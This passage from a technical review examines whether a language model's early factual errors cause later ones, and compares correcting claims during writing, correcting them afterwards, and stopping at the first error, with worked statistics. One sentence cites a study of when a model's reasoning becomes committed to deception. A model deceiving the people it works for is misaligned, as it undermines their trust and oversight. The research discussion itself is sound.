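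Annotators in Min and colleagues' study of biographies could mark such claims as irrelevant. Sadi and colleagues' protocol has no such category. It does describe the count as the number of claims "contradicted by the gold answer", which might have led annotators to fail a sentence that repeated Edison's role in the lamp. A sentence about his birthplace would probably pass on either reading, though, because it doesn't contradict the name of the real developer.

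This matters because the correct answers to SimpleQA questions are often obscure, and a person inventing a plausible wrong answer may well choose someone better known. The model can then write several true sentences about the famous wrong engineer but mostly guesses about the obscure correct one. A real advantage of the correct answer could therefore disappear from the results, or even reverse. The original answers had the same weakness, but for those the researchers had already chosen cases with a false dependent claim.

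Vagueness could also distort the results. The annotators ignored scene-setting and uncheckable praise. A continuation that says the engineer "made an important contribution to the field" can be as long as one that names a university, but it can't be marked false. Continuations of equal length may therefore contain different numbers of checkable claims. The annotators also didn't count true claims, so the results don't give factual precision, the share of checkable claims that are true.

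### Mostly one small model

The pooled result largely reflects the 7-billion-parameter model, since 72 of the 111 answers came from it. The other 39 came from the remaining two models, out of 400 answers, a rate of about 10% compared with 36% for the small model.

If the wrong replacement worked as well as the correct one only in the small model, the pooled figures might not show it. With 39 answers, the margin of error on the difference between the two replacements is about 22 points, so a substantial advantage for the correct replacement in the larger models could easily be missed. The larger models are also more likely to have accurate information about the correct answer to draw on once it is supplied. Each model family appears at only one size, so a difference between the models could come from size, training or the reasoning trace.

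### What the models knew

Sadi and colleagues used the separate question to test whether the models had the correct information all along. Because 2 of the 111 answers were right, they concluded that the results don't show a model recovering suppressed knowledge.

The low figure was almost inevitable. The first false claim in these answers was defined as one that contradicted the SimpleQA reference answer, so the model had already got that question wrong. The separate check asked for the same fact in a shorter form at the same temperature, and a model that had just answered "Berlin" would normally answer "Berlin" again.

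In their separate questions, Zhang and colleagues asked the model about the supporting claim, such as a factor of 9677, not about the original answer. They also asked it to judge a statement, which is often easier than producing one. A comparable test for Sørbakk would be to ask the model whether she worked in Reinholt's laboratory. If the model answered no, it would have written a claim it could recognise as false.

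A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them write the rest. Across three sets of English questions, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. In checks on Llama-3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, while a generic opening phrase had no effect.

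This result need not contradict the one from Sadi and colleagues, even though the truth of the inserted text clearly matters here, because the two experiments measure different things. Sok and colleagues scored the answer itself, which is unlikely to be right if it starts with the wrong token. The correct first token also gives away some of the answer, especially when it is most of a name. Sadi and colleagues supplied the whole answer and scored what came after it.

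Sok and colleagues tried to distinguish whether a correct opening gives the model a hint or draws out knowledge it already has. They compared correct openings with wrong ones that belonged to the same type of answer and that the model had rated about equally likely. The model continued the correct openings more confidently. By reasoning at length, it could also correct most of the errors that the first token fixed. So the model does know the correct answer to some of the questions it gets wrong, although the share may be much smaller on SimpleQA, whose questions are harder.

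A correct start doesn't always lead to a correct answer. Another paper with the same main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), changed the model's internal state at the first step instead of its text. The model then produced the right first token in 83% to 93% of failures, but the full right answer in only 31% to 38%. Like the Bergen example, this suggests that a model can start from a correction and still be unable to complete the answer.

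### Other experiments that edit earlier text

Few other researchers have replaced a false claim in ordinary factual text and counted the errors that followed. Zhao and colleagues did the reverse, planting errors instead of correcting them. GPT-4o knew most of the facts involved, so their test covers the case that Sadi and colleagues' selection left out, but only for small errors on which little else depended.

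In the DNA task described earlier, Amit and colleagues did find that the correctness of earlier letters affected later ones, even though each letter can be worked out without the ones before it. The share of correct letters in the whole prefix had roughly twice as much influence as the share among the last ten. If factual prose worked the same way, correcting one claim would help most in a short text, because it would raise the share of correct claims by 20 percentage points in a text with five claims but only 2 points in a text with fifty.

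The DNA task's prompt contains everything needed to complete it, whereas the SimpleQA models had to rely on what they had learned in training. That might be why a true prefix helped in one case and not in the other. The comparison is loose because models averaged only 37.8% precision on the DNA task, and a sequence of letters has no equivalent of an invented professor.

*Tracing the Cascade* (2026) replaces false claims with corrections in the records of scientific agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. It keeps the earlier steps fixed and reruns the rest. If the final answer changes from wrong to right, the method identifies the edited claims as the root cause. If not, it tries other edits until one succeeds or the budget runs out.

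As with Sadi and colleagues' result, a rerun may succeed for reasons other than the correction. If a rerun with no correction would succeed 20% of the time, five attempts would produce at least one success 67% of the time. A successful rerun can therefore point to a "root cause" that had nothing to do with the failure. Reruns with a wrong replacement, or with no edit, would show how often this happens.

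A replacement can also fail because the error survives somewhere else. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) studied false details that pass from one generated article to the next. In one case, an article said that some accounts placed an event in Houston, and the edit replaced the city with "one location". In one sample, every later article from both models tested still contained the complete error, with or without the edit. The edit removed the detail without correcting it, and the model writing a later article could reconstruct the claim from the rest of the material. Within a single answer, deleting everything after the first false claim avoids most of this problem if the question and the earlier sentences don't point to the same error.

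### The missing experiment

The snowballing account makes its clearest prediction about a largely untested case, in which a model gets wrong a fact it could have given correctly and then makes claims that depend on it. A model that knows about Sørbakk's years in Bergen should write true things after "Bergen" and false things after "Vienna". If it knows nothing about either period, both continuations will be guesses, and the truth of the first claim should make little difference. Sadi and colleagues tested almost only cases where the model lacked this knowledge.

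Before looking at the model's long answers, researchers running a follow-up should sort the questions by how reliably the model answers each one alone. They could ask each question 20 times and form three groups: questions the model nearly always gets right, questions it gets right only with the first token supplied, and questions it gets wrong even then. They should also test the model on a few related facts, such as who taught at the college in Bergen, because a repaired answer would draw on those facts.

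The researchers would then sample many long answers and keep those in which the model stated the wrong fact without being led to it. This will be rare on familiar questions, so it may take hundreds of samples, or prompts that make the model answer before reasoning. If there are still too few errors, the researchers could plant some and report the results for planted and natural errors separately. They would need to keep every answer with a wrong first claim, whether or not more errors followed, because selecting on later errors made the earlier result so hard to interpret.

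Each of these answers would need the following continuations:

- The original false claim stays, and the model continues afresh.
- The researchers reword the sentence but keep the false claim, to measure the effect of an edit alone.
- The correct fact replaces it.
- Two different wrong facts replace it, one about as obscure as the correct answer and one better known.
- The researchers delete the claim and let the model write its own replacement.

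To find when a model becomes committed to deceiving someone, *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) fixes the model's reasoning up to a given sentence, samples new continuations, and estimates how often the outcome is deceptive. The same procedure would work with false claims as the outcome. Sampling twenty continuations per condition at a temperature above 0, each cut off after eight claims, would separate the effect of the edit from chance variation between samples. The inserted text should appear as the model's own earlier words, and any reasoning trace that contains the old answer should be removed.

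Annotators would need to score each later claim twice, first as a statement about the person in the question and then as a statement about the person the text named. They should separately mark whether it depends on the first claim. Edison's birthplace would fail the first check and pass the second, and readers could see how much the results depend on which check is used.

The main result would be the difference between correct and wrong replacements within each group of questions.

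| What the model knows | If early errors cause later ones | If any fresh start is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The fact and related details | Correct replacement clearly better than wrong | No difference |
| The fact, but no related details | Small difference | No difference |
| Neither | Little or no difference | No difference |

Comparing each kind of replacement with a fresh continuation of the original text would show how much the replacement helps beyond simply resampling. If both kinds did better than the fresh continuation by the same margin, even on familiar questions, that would mean the benefit comes from removing the false claim.

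The experiment would have to be larger than the one Sadi and colleagues ran. With one continuation per condition and errors in a little under half of the continuations, it takes about 170 questions to reliably detect a 15-point difference in error rate between correct and wrong replacements. Showing that this difference is 15 points larger for familiar questions than for unfamiliar ones takes about 350 questions in each group. Drawing twenty continuations per condition would reduce those numbers, but by less than a factor of twenty, because answers to the same question all depend on what the model knows about it.

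## Correcting each sentence as it is written, or the whole answer afterwards

A fact-checking program can run while a model is writing or after it has finished. If early errors cause later ones, checking during writing should leave fewer errors, because the model continues from corrected text. A check at the end can repair the same claims, but by then the model has already continued from the uncorrected text. A fair test would vary only the timing and keep the detector, evidence and repair method the same.

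Most studies instead compare correction during writing with no correction at all. The fall in errors then includes both false claims that the system found and fixed and false claims that the model would have written after an uncorrected error but didn't. Fixing claims can greatly reduce errors even if snowballing doesn't exist.

### Three systems from 2023

Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, had GPT-3.5 write articles one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the model listed its key concepts, such as a date or a place, and software looked up the probability of the least likely token in each concept. If that probability was low, the model checked the concept by writing a yes-or-no question about it and answering the question from web search results. If the concept failed the check, the model rewrote the sentence using those results and continued from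 the new version. In one example, the opening sentence said the baseball pitcher Rick Mahler was born in Jupiter, Florida, and the model changed this to Austin, Texas.

*EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) also worked sentence by sentence but checked every factual concept against evidence, however confident the model was. The model revised false concepts to match the evidence, and rewrote the whole sentence if the evidence neither supported nor contradicted a concept. It then checked the sentence again and continued from the corrected version. In biographies, it added a "not sure" warning to any claim that still lacked support.

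CoBa (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023, *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*) corrects summaries token by token as the model writes them. In this setting, a false claim is one that the source document does not support. A token triggers a correction if its probability is below a threshold (0.2 for one of the two models tested). In a second version, a token also triggers a correction if its meaning is too far from that of every word in the source. The software deletes the token and tries another. If no alternative passes, it also deletes the previous token, and the model continues from the shortened text.

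In one illustration, the source describes someone who lives with a dog, and the partial summary reads "I live in". This is not false yet, but the source names no place, so any place the model adds would be invented. Backtracking replaces "in" with "with", and the summary becomes "I live with my dog". The method can therefore correct a word that makes a false claim hard to avoid, before the model writes the claim.

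Low probability mainly marks where an invented passage begins. Liu and colleagues found that the first token of such a passage had an average probability of about 0.2, against 0.5 to 0.6 for non-hallucinated tokens, and that probability rose again after it. This fits Chakrabarti's finding that uncertainty signals are weaker after the first error. With CoBa, an automatic score for how well news summaries matched their sources rose from 0.765 to 0.821, or to 0.865 with the distance check. The score covers the whole summary, so it doesn't measure how many later errors CoBa prevented.

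### A rough split of the gain

Varshney and colleagues hand-labelled the first five sentences of articles on 150 topics. The next sentence was more often false than true if the article already contained an error, and more often true if it didn't. The imbalance after an error grew from the second sentence to the fifth. They concluded that one hallucination causes another, but harder topics and harder later sentences could also explain the pattern, as they could Chakrabarti's ratios.

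Their figures for the separate steps are more useful here. They measured detection with every concept checked, not just the uncertain ones.

| Step | Rate |
|---|---|
| False concepts that the check caught | 87.7% |
| False sentences that it flagged | 86.0% |
| True sentences that it flagged by mistake | 48.0% |
| Correctly flagged sentences that the repair fixed | 57.6% |
| Wrongly flagged sentences that the repair made false | 3.1% |

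Without correction, 47.5% of GPT-3.5's sentences were false. Flagging 86.0% of those and fixing 57.6% of the flagged ones would remove about half of the false sentences, so direct repairs alone should bring the rate down to about 24%. True sentences made false by the correction would add almost a point. The full system got the rate down to 14.5%, about ten points lower than this estimate.

Prevented errors could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. If each sentence directly affects only the next, a false sentence would have to raise the next one's chance of being false by about 80 percentage points to produce such a large drop within five sentences. That is almost twice the 42-point gap in Qwen3-8B's answers, which was almost certainly too high. The method also allows search results to stay in the prompt for the next sentence, which would give the model new facts. Repairs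 may also work better when the sentences before them are already correct.

Varshney and colleagues argue that correcting an article only after it is finished is too late to influence the sentences that follow an error, but the 14.5% figure comes from a comparison with uncorrected GPT-3.5. Their test on 50 multi-step questions includes a better baseline, GPT-3.5 with search results for the whole question. GPT-3.5 got 54% wrong on its own, 38% with those search results, and 26% when the system checked and corrected each step. The last two figures differ by only six questions, and checking each step also meant more searches, so the model had better evidence as well as earlier corrections.

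### Comparisons with methods that edit finished text

Kang and colleagues compared their system with methods that correct a finished answer. They measured factual precision on the 183 people from Min and colleagues' biography test.

| Model and evidence | No correction | Corrected afterwards | Corrected during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B, own knowledge only | 55.9% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, web search | 36.8% | 37.8% | 76.9% |
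| GPT-3.5 Turbo, web search | 71.8% | 74.3% | 94.5% |

In the first row, the method that corrects afterwards is chain-of-verification, in which a model drafts a full answer, asks itself questions about the facts and revises the draft. In the other two rows, the method is RARR, which searches for evidence about a finished text and edits what the evidence doesn't support, while trying to leave the rest unchanged.

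Timing is unlikely to explain the huge gaps in the last two rows. RARR hardly improved the biographies, so it must have left most of the errors uncorrected, including those not caused by earlier errors. EVER checks every concept and can rewrite whole sentences, which would give it a large advantage even on finished text.

The 1.5-point gap in the first row is more plausibly an effect of timing, but the two methods use different checks, and the score for chain-of-verification comes from another paper. When EVER's correction step was repeated up to four times on GPT-3.5's biographies, the score varied between 93.8% and 95.2%, with no steady improvement. So the gap is about as large as the variation between versions that should perform almost equally well.

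The results were similar on 500 questions that require several steps of reasoning. EVER gave the exact answer to 42.3%, compared with 40.3% for CRITIC, which corrects the reasoning chain as a whole. Kang and colleagues suggest that CRITIC did worse because it could not stop errors from snowballing between steps. That is possible, but the CRITIC figure also comes from another paper, and the gap is ten questions.

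### The same checker at two different times

*Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (Ko, Baek and Hwang, 2025) comes closest to testing timing alone. A small model, fine-tuned for the task, marked each sentence of an answer as true or false. In the streaming condition, GPT-4o rewrote only the sentences marked false, one after another, with the earlier corrections as context. In the other condition, it rewrote the entire answer if any sentence was marked false. Both conditions used the same marks.

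The table shows results on a set of ambiguous questions, answered without retrieved documents. The score measures how accurately a separate program could find the right answers in the text.

| Model that wrote the answers | No correction | Whole answer rewritten | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 23.7 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.8 | 29.6 | 29.4 |

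The two conditions scored almost the same, so the direct gain from correcting errors was about equal either way. The experiment could not show whether correcting a sentence prevents later errors, because the researchers generated all the answers in advance and then split them into sentences. The model that wrote an answer never continued from a corrected sentence. Working sentence by sentence had the advantage of leaving about 40% fewer tokens to rewrite on these questions.

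All three models also got nearly the same score, which suggests that the quality of the final text depended mostly on GPT-4o's rewriting. The corrections made GPT-4o's own answers worse.

This would become the missing experiment if the answering model wrote each new sentence from the corrected text and researchers recorded whether that sentence was false before anyone repaired it. If fewer sentences were false as first written, the corrections would have prevented errors. The experiment would also need a plain resample as a control.

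Ko and colleagues offer a different sort of evidence that errors spread. They call an answer derailed if every sentence from the first false one to the end is false, and on average 37.6% of the incorrect answers were derailed. But an answer whose only false sentence is its last one also seems to count. If answers had three sentences, each with an independent 30% chance of being false, 36% of the incorrect answers would be derailed even though no error led to another.

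Singh and Pawar (2026) found a much larger effect of timing in *The Hallucination Snowball*. They built a chain of four AI agents that extracted figures from company filings, calculated changes, wrote a report and reviewed it. They planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output and used a program to compare later numbers with the correct values. When the program ran after every agent, 16.2% of the planted errors survived, compared with 58.4% when it ran only at the end and 60.7% with no checking.

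In Singh and Pawar's comparison, the final check could detect errors but not correct them, while the earlier checks passed corrections to the next agent. Most of the 42-point gap is therefore probably due to whether errors were corrected, although Singh and Pawar say that only the timing differed.

Their detection rates are better evidence for checking early. In a separate run without corrections, a similar program detected 91.9% of the planted errors after the first agent but only 67.1% after the last. By then, a wrong cost figure might have become a growth rate or a remark about rising costs, which is harder to match to the original number. Later agents may also have left out some wrong figures, which would explain part of the drop. Still, the same checker may catch fewer errors in a finished text than it would have earlier.

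### How much of the gain is prevention?

To estimate how large a prevented gain to expect, suppose a text contains 40 claims, of which 8 are false. The detector catches 80% of false claims and repairs succeed 60% of the time, so the system fixes 48% of false claims. If it runs on the finished text, it fixes 3.84 of the 8 on average and leaves 4.16, however strongly one error leads to another.

During writing, a successful repair also lowers the risk of error in the claims after it. As before, let $d$ be the amount by which a false claim raises the next claim's chance of being false. If $x_t$ is the chance that the model writes claim $t$ falsely, before any repair, then

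$$x_{t+1} = 0.2(1-d) + 0.52\,d\,x_t$$

The first term is the chance of an error after a true claim, chosen so that 20% of claims would be false without correction. The 0.52 is there because 52% of false claims stay in the text after the system has done its work. Starting at $x_1 = 0.2$ and adding up all 40 claims gives these expected numbers:

| | Corrected afterwards | During writing, $d = 0.1$ | During writing, $d = 0.3$ |
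|---|---|---|---|
| False claims the model writes | 8.00 | 7.61 | 6.68 |
| Fixed directly | 3.84 | 3.65 | 3.20 |
| Prevented | 0 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| False claims left at the end | 4.16 | 3.96 | 3.47 |

With $d = 0.1$, the value estimated earlier for GPT-4o's biographies, prevention accounts for about 10% of the total reduction. With $d = 0.3$, which is higher than the 0.21 from Qwen3-8B's mixed answers, it accounts for 29%. The counts of prevented errors are slightly lower than $d/(1-d)$ per repair, because the system also repairs some of the errors further down the chain.

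Correcting each sentence as it is written has an even smaller advantage over a check at the end, because that check would have fixed almost half of the errors that early correction prevents. Correcting during writing leaves 0.2 fewer false claims than the final check if $d$ is 0.1, and 0.7 fewer if $d$ is 0.3.

If the detector misses the first false claim, there are 0.48 fewer repairs on average, whether the check runs during writing or afterwards. When it runs during writing, the missed claim also leads to a few more later errors, but this only slightly reduces the number of errors prevented.

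If the system changes a true claim to a false one, it does more damage while the answer is being written than afterwards, because it not only adds an error but also gives the model a false claim to continue from.

| Case | Prevented, $d = 0.1$ | Prevented, $d = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| First false claim missed | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| One true claim made false | 0.29 | 0.97 |

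These figures hold only if the mistake happens early enough to have its full effect. They also leave out the new false claim, which adds one error. When $d$ is 0.1, that is more than early correction prevents in total.

Wrong repairs do happen. At Varshney and colleagues' rates for concepts, we would expect about 0.3 wrong repairs among the 32 true claims. An audit in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found that corrections fixed 38 of 59 genuine hallucinations (64%). In 15 other cases, the checker rejected a correct claim and the system rewrote it into an error. Repairs can also remove a false claim without supplying the true one, as happened with 87 of the 266 errors that the checks caught in Singh and Pawar's chain of agents.

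A difference of 0.2 claims in 40 is half a percentage point of factual precision. With 183 biographies of 40 claims each, the standard error of the comparison would be about half a point even if every claim were independent, so an effect of this size would be hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 1,400 biographies in each condition. The published comparisons are therefore too small to show whether timing matters when $d$ is around 0.1.

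The result is very different when nearly every claim depends on the one before. If $d$ were 0.8, correcting during writing would prevent about five of the eight false claims and leave 1.5, whereas a check at the end would leave 4.2. A long calculation or an explanation of a wrong yes-or-no answer may be closer to this case than a biography is.

### Real-time correction in mathematics

Calculations are a good place to look for prevented errors because the final answer usually depends on earlier steps. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, used a computer algebra program to check equations as a model wrote them. If the two sides of an equation didn't match, the program deleted any text after it and added a note that the line was wrong, usually with the two conflicting values. The wrong equation stayed in the text, and the model had to work out the correction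 itself.

Three open models attempted 2,700 problems five times each. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The researchers also ran the same detector on uncorrected solutions, so that they could compare flagged solutions with and without correction. Accuracy was 6.0 to 10.2 points higher with correction among solutions with a flagged equation, and barely changed among the rest.

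The score counts final answers, not equations, so this gain comes largely from preventing later errors. With correction, between 21% and 51% of the flagged solutions that had been wrong ended in a right answer. Some of those would have come right on any new attempt, but the comparison with uncorrected solutions reduces this problem.

Correction helped most on problems the model could already solve some of the time. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems it had solved in one, two or three of four other attempts without correction. Problems it had solved in none of those attempts improved much less. This fits the earlier suggestion that a correction helps mainly when the model has learned enough to continue correctly.

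Elimelech and colleagues did not test the same check on finished solutions. A late check could work nearly as well if the software deleted everything after the first wrong equation. The main advantage of checking in real time may be that it wastes less text. The software discarded only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens on average.

*interwhen* (2026) measures the effect of feedback alone by replaying the same reasoning traces with and without the checker's messages, on mazes and map questions with four possible answers. Including a message raised the average probability of the right answer by 0.33 on the mazes and 0.08 on the maps. So feedback can improve what a model writes next even when the earlier text stays the same, though some messages may help by ruling out answers.

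### Later sentences in image captions

The most direct measurement of prevented errors in descriptive text comes from image captions. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), researchers edited the second sentence of a caption to remove mentions of objects that weren't in the picture. In later sentences, the model was less likely to mention other absent objects, and more likely to mention real ones, than with ordinary greedy decoding. Correcting the third sentence had a similar effect. The comparison covers only later sentences, so it excludes the errors removed by the correction itself. However, it doesn't show whether any other change to the second sentence would have worked as well.

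Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, report a larger overall improvement from a detector that uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next token. When a named object seems to lack support in the image, the software goes back to the start of the name, blocks that word and its synonyms, and lets the model continue. On one benchmark, this cut the measure of hallucinated objects by 43.6%, while the captions still covered almost as many real objects. That figure includes the objects the software blocked, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from preventing later errors.

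Early correction may also work unusually well for captions, because the model can base the next sentence on the picture instead of relying on what it learned in training.

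## Stopping at the first error instead of repairing it

The systems in the previous section let the model continue after a correction. A simpler option is to end the text at the first error. This prevents later errors whichever of the three views is correct, so fewer errors are not evidence of snowballing. The important measure is how many true claims are lost along with the false ones.

### Do true claims come first?

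Stopping early makes the most sense if a text starts out accurate and gets worse. *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern in 500 biographies by Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. A program split each biography into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The biographies averaged about 44 claims each, and Wikipedia supported 44.6% of them.

To measure the pattern, they defined a semantic drift score. For a text with $N$ claims, let $s_i$ be 1 if claim $i$ is supported and 0 if not. The score tries every place $k$ where the text could be cut in two, and takes the best result:

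$$\mathrm{SD} = \max_{k}\ \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i + \frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}(1-s_i)\right]$$

The first term is the share of claims before the cut that are true, and the second is the share of claims after it that are false. The drift point is the best cut. A minimum number of claims on each side can also be set.

Take a biography of twelve claims in this order, with T for true and F for false: T T F T T T F F F T F F. Three of the possible cuts are:

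| Cut after claim | True before the cut | False after the cut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 2 | 0.80 |

No other cut does better than the one after claim 6, so the score is 0.83.

The 500 biographies averaged 0.78, and six other models, including GPT-4, scored between 0.77 and 0.80. A text with no clear order would score higher than the 0.5 or so that Spataru and colleagues expected, because the formula picks the best of many cuts. Suppose 44.6% of a text's 44 claims are true, the first claim is true, and the rest are in random order. If the formula allows a side with only one claim, a cut after the first claim already gives 0.78. An easy opening such as "She was a chemist" could therefore produce the average score even if accuracy did not decline later in the text.

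Their shuffling test is better evidence. For the roughly 40% of texts that scored at least 0.75, they put the true and false labels in random order 1,000 times. On average, fewer than 2% of the shuffles scored as high as the real text. This suggests that true claims tend to come first in those texts. However, the test exaggerates how unusual the order is, because shuffling breaks up groups of false claims that came from a single mistake. The Wikipedia check may also have counted some true details late in the text as false.

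Facts exhaustion and snowballing would each produce this pattern, so it doesn't reveal the cause. One of the examples fits neither explanation very well. A biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand described her as a former flight attendant, then as a former actress, model, beauty queen, Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World. The false claims repeated the form of a true sentence. Replacing "actress" with something true might not have ended the repetition, but stopping there would have.

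### The price in true claims

Spataru and colleagues first cut every text at its drift point. A real system couldn't do this, because finding the drift point requires knowing which claims are true, but the results provide a standard for judging other rules. They then tried two kinds of rule that a real system could use.

One rule ended the text as soon as the end marker was among the model's five or ten most probable next tokens. The other, like semantic entropy, measured inconsistency between a model's answers. It compared each sentence with three more biographies of the same person by the same model, and gave higher scores to sentences that matched them poorly. The text ended before the first sentence that scored more than a set percentage above the opening sentence.

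They also tried resampling without stopping. The model wrote five versions of each sentence, and the software kept the one that best matched the other biographies. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages.

| Method | Claims per text | Supported | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stopping | 43.9 | 44.6% | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| Cut at the drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 8.2 | 1.8 |
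| End marker in top 5 | 14.5 | 58.0% | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| End marker in top 10 | 5.4 | 70.3% | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Inconsistency up 70% | 17.7 | 64.8% | 11.4 | 6.2 |
| Inconsistency up 50% | 13.4 | 67.6% | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Inconsistency up 30% | 9.7 | 70.2% | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| Resampling only | 40.2 | 53.3% | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| Resampling, then stopping at 50% | 17.1 | 67.2% | 11.5 | 5.6 |

Cutting at the drift point removed 92% of the false claims but also 58% of the true ones. It removed about 0.5 true claims for each false one, which is better than the 0.8 expected from deleting claims at random but still a large loss.

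Resampling alone was the only method in the table that didn't reduce the number of true claims. The texts had about two more true claims than before and between five and six fewer false ones. However, it left far more false claims than any stopping rule did and needed about forty times as much computation as writing the text once. Each chosen sentence became part of the prefix, so some of the improvement could come from preventing snowballing, but the experiment doesn't separate that from the benefit of choosing better sentences.

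The advantage of stopping was less clear outside biographies. On 5,000 Wikipedia topics, the top-five rule raised one score, based on answering questions about the text, from 30.9 to 36.6, but lowered another, for overlap with the real article's facts, from 19.5 to 12.7. Resampling raised both scores.

### The drift point is not the first false claim

Cutting the text at the drift point keeps an average of 1.8 false claims, because the drift point can come after early mistakes if enough true claims follow them. In the twelve-claim example, stopping there keeps five of the six true claims, compared with only two when stopping before the first false claim.

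Stopping at the first false claim would have left very little of Llama 2's biographies. Only 34 of the 500, fewer than 7%, had ten true claims before the first false one. If every claim had the same chance of being true, a 7% chance of ten in a row would imply about 76% per claim, and an average of about three true claims before the first error, out of nearly twenty claims in total. This estimate is rough, since accuracy varies a lot between people and falls as a text goes on, but stopping this early would clearly lose a lot of text.

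Stopping suits only texts that start with true claims and then turn false, so some texts have no good place to stop. Biographies of people who rarely appear in training text tended to have either high or low drift scores. Spataru and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes gave the few facts it had learned and then started making things up, and sometimes mixed true and false claims from the beginning.

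### A good rule, or just a shorter text?

If true claims come first, cutting off the end of an answer will raise the share of claims that are true, even if the cut ignores content. A stopping rule should therefore be judged by whether it does better than a blind cut to the same length. *Beyond Truncation* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about rules for shortening wordy answers. The paper's own rule, which used the model's uncertainty to decide when to stop, removed 20% to 34% of the tokens on test questions and passed the paper's quality checks on three models.

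The rule ended an answer at the first uncertain step after a preset length of roughly 380 to 400 tokens, regardless of what the answer said. In the audited answers, it removed 56 sentences with new content and none of the 12 redundant ones.

Spataru and colleagues did not include a blind cut of this kind. The closest comparison is between two of their rules that left similar lengths of text. The 50% inconsistency rule left 13.4 claims, of which 67.6% were supported, while the top-five rule left 14.5 claims, of which 58.0% were supported. So looking for inconsistency probably helps, but the gain over a blind cut could be much smaller than the 23-point gain over the full text.

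### The failed attempt to bring the model back

Spataru and colleagues also asked whether outside information could get a drifting model to state correct facts again. They showed Llama 2 one example of how to query Atlas, a question-answering system that looks up documents. When the model was about to state a fact, it could write a question such as "Where was Napoleon born?" and use the answer to finish the sentence. The software then removed the question from the text.

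With one call per biography, 43.9% of claims were supported, slightly below the 44.6% without calls. With unlimited calls, 54.4% were supported, but the biographies shrank to about 19 claims, and 54 of the 500 contained no claims. The 70% inconsistency rule left nearly as many claims, and 64.8% of those were supported.

They give several reasons for the failure. The model did not cope with wrong answers from Atlas, and showing it more examples, including some where it should ignore the answer, made things worse. It asked questions when convenient rather than when it lacked a fact. It also tended to start a new paragraph about the calls themselves and invent details of when they had been made. The biographies that improved most had simple questions about almost every fact.

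This is weak evidence against repair. The calls supplied facts for sentences the model was still writing, and any earlier false claims stayed in the prefix. Nobody located the first false claim or checked that its replacement was true. The model was also older and had not been trained to use such a tool.

A single call was unlikely to show an effect anyway. Correcting one claim in 44 raises the supported share by 2.3 percentage points. One repair might also prevent 0.27 later errors, on the earlier estimate from Chakrabarti's figures, which would bring the gain to 2.9 points. If the supported share varies between texts with a standard deviation of 25 points, a comparison between two sets of 500 texts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so even a perfect repair would have been only just detectable.

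Another test in the same paper comes closer to repair. The researchers used the inconsistency rule to stop each text, then let the model continue from that point by resampling. This added only 2.1 claims per text and lowered the supported share by 1.7 points, which implies that roughly 50% to 60% of the added claims were true, depending on the threshold, compared with 31% to 37% in the original continuations. The model could sometimes do better from the shortened prefix, but it soon ran out of new sentences, and choosing the best of five versions may explain the improvement.

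### Stopping a more accurate model

The trade-off is much worse for a model that makes fewer mistakes. In the GPT-4o biographies that Zhao and colleagues collected, precision fell by only four points between 100 and 500 words. If claims are evenly spaced, cutting the longer texts to 100 words removes eight or nine true claims for every false one.

Even a perfect detector would barely improve on that. If each of $N$ claims has a chance $q$ of being false, the average number of true claims before the first false one is

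$$\frac{(1-q)\left(1-(1-q)^N\right)}{q}$$

If errors occur independently, a text with 60 claims and a 9% error rate has, on average, about 10 true claims before the first false one. Stopping there would remove all 5.4 expected false claims, but also 44 or 45 of the 54.6 expected true ones, or about eight true claims for each false one. When errors are rare and scattered, the first one doesn't reliably show where the text stops being useful.

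Real detectors also raise false alarms, and these do far more damage to a stopping system than to a repair system. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote them. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the best classifier caught 72% of invented items and wrongly flagged 10% of genuine ones.

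If false alarms were independent, a system that stopped at the first flag would cut off an error-free answer after about nine items on average, and an error-free answer with 40 items would have only a 1.5% chance of reaching the end. A repair system would check four of the 40 unnecessarily and keep going. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more errors.

Obeso and colleagues tested stopping on SimpleQA's short questions, with the system replacing any flagged answer with an admission that it didn't know. Without monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They consider this too large a loss for practical use.

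### Training a model to stop

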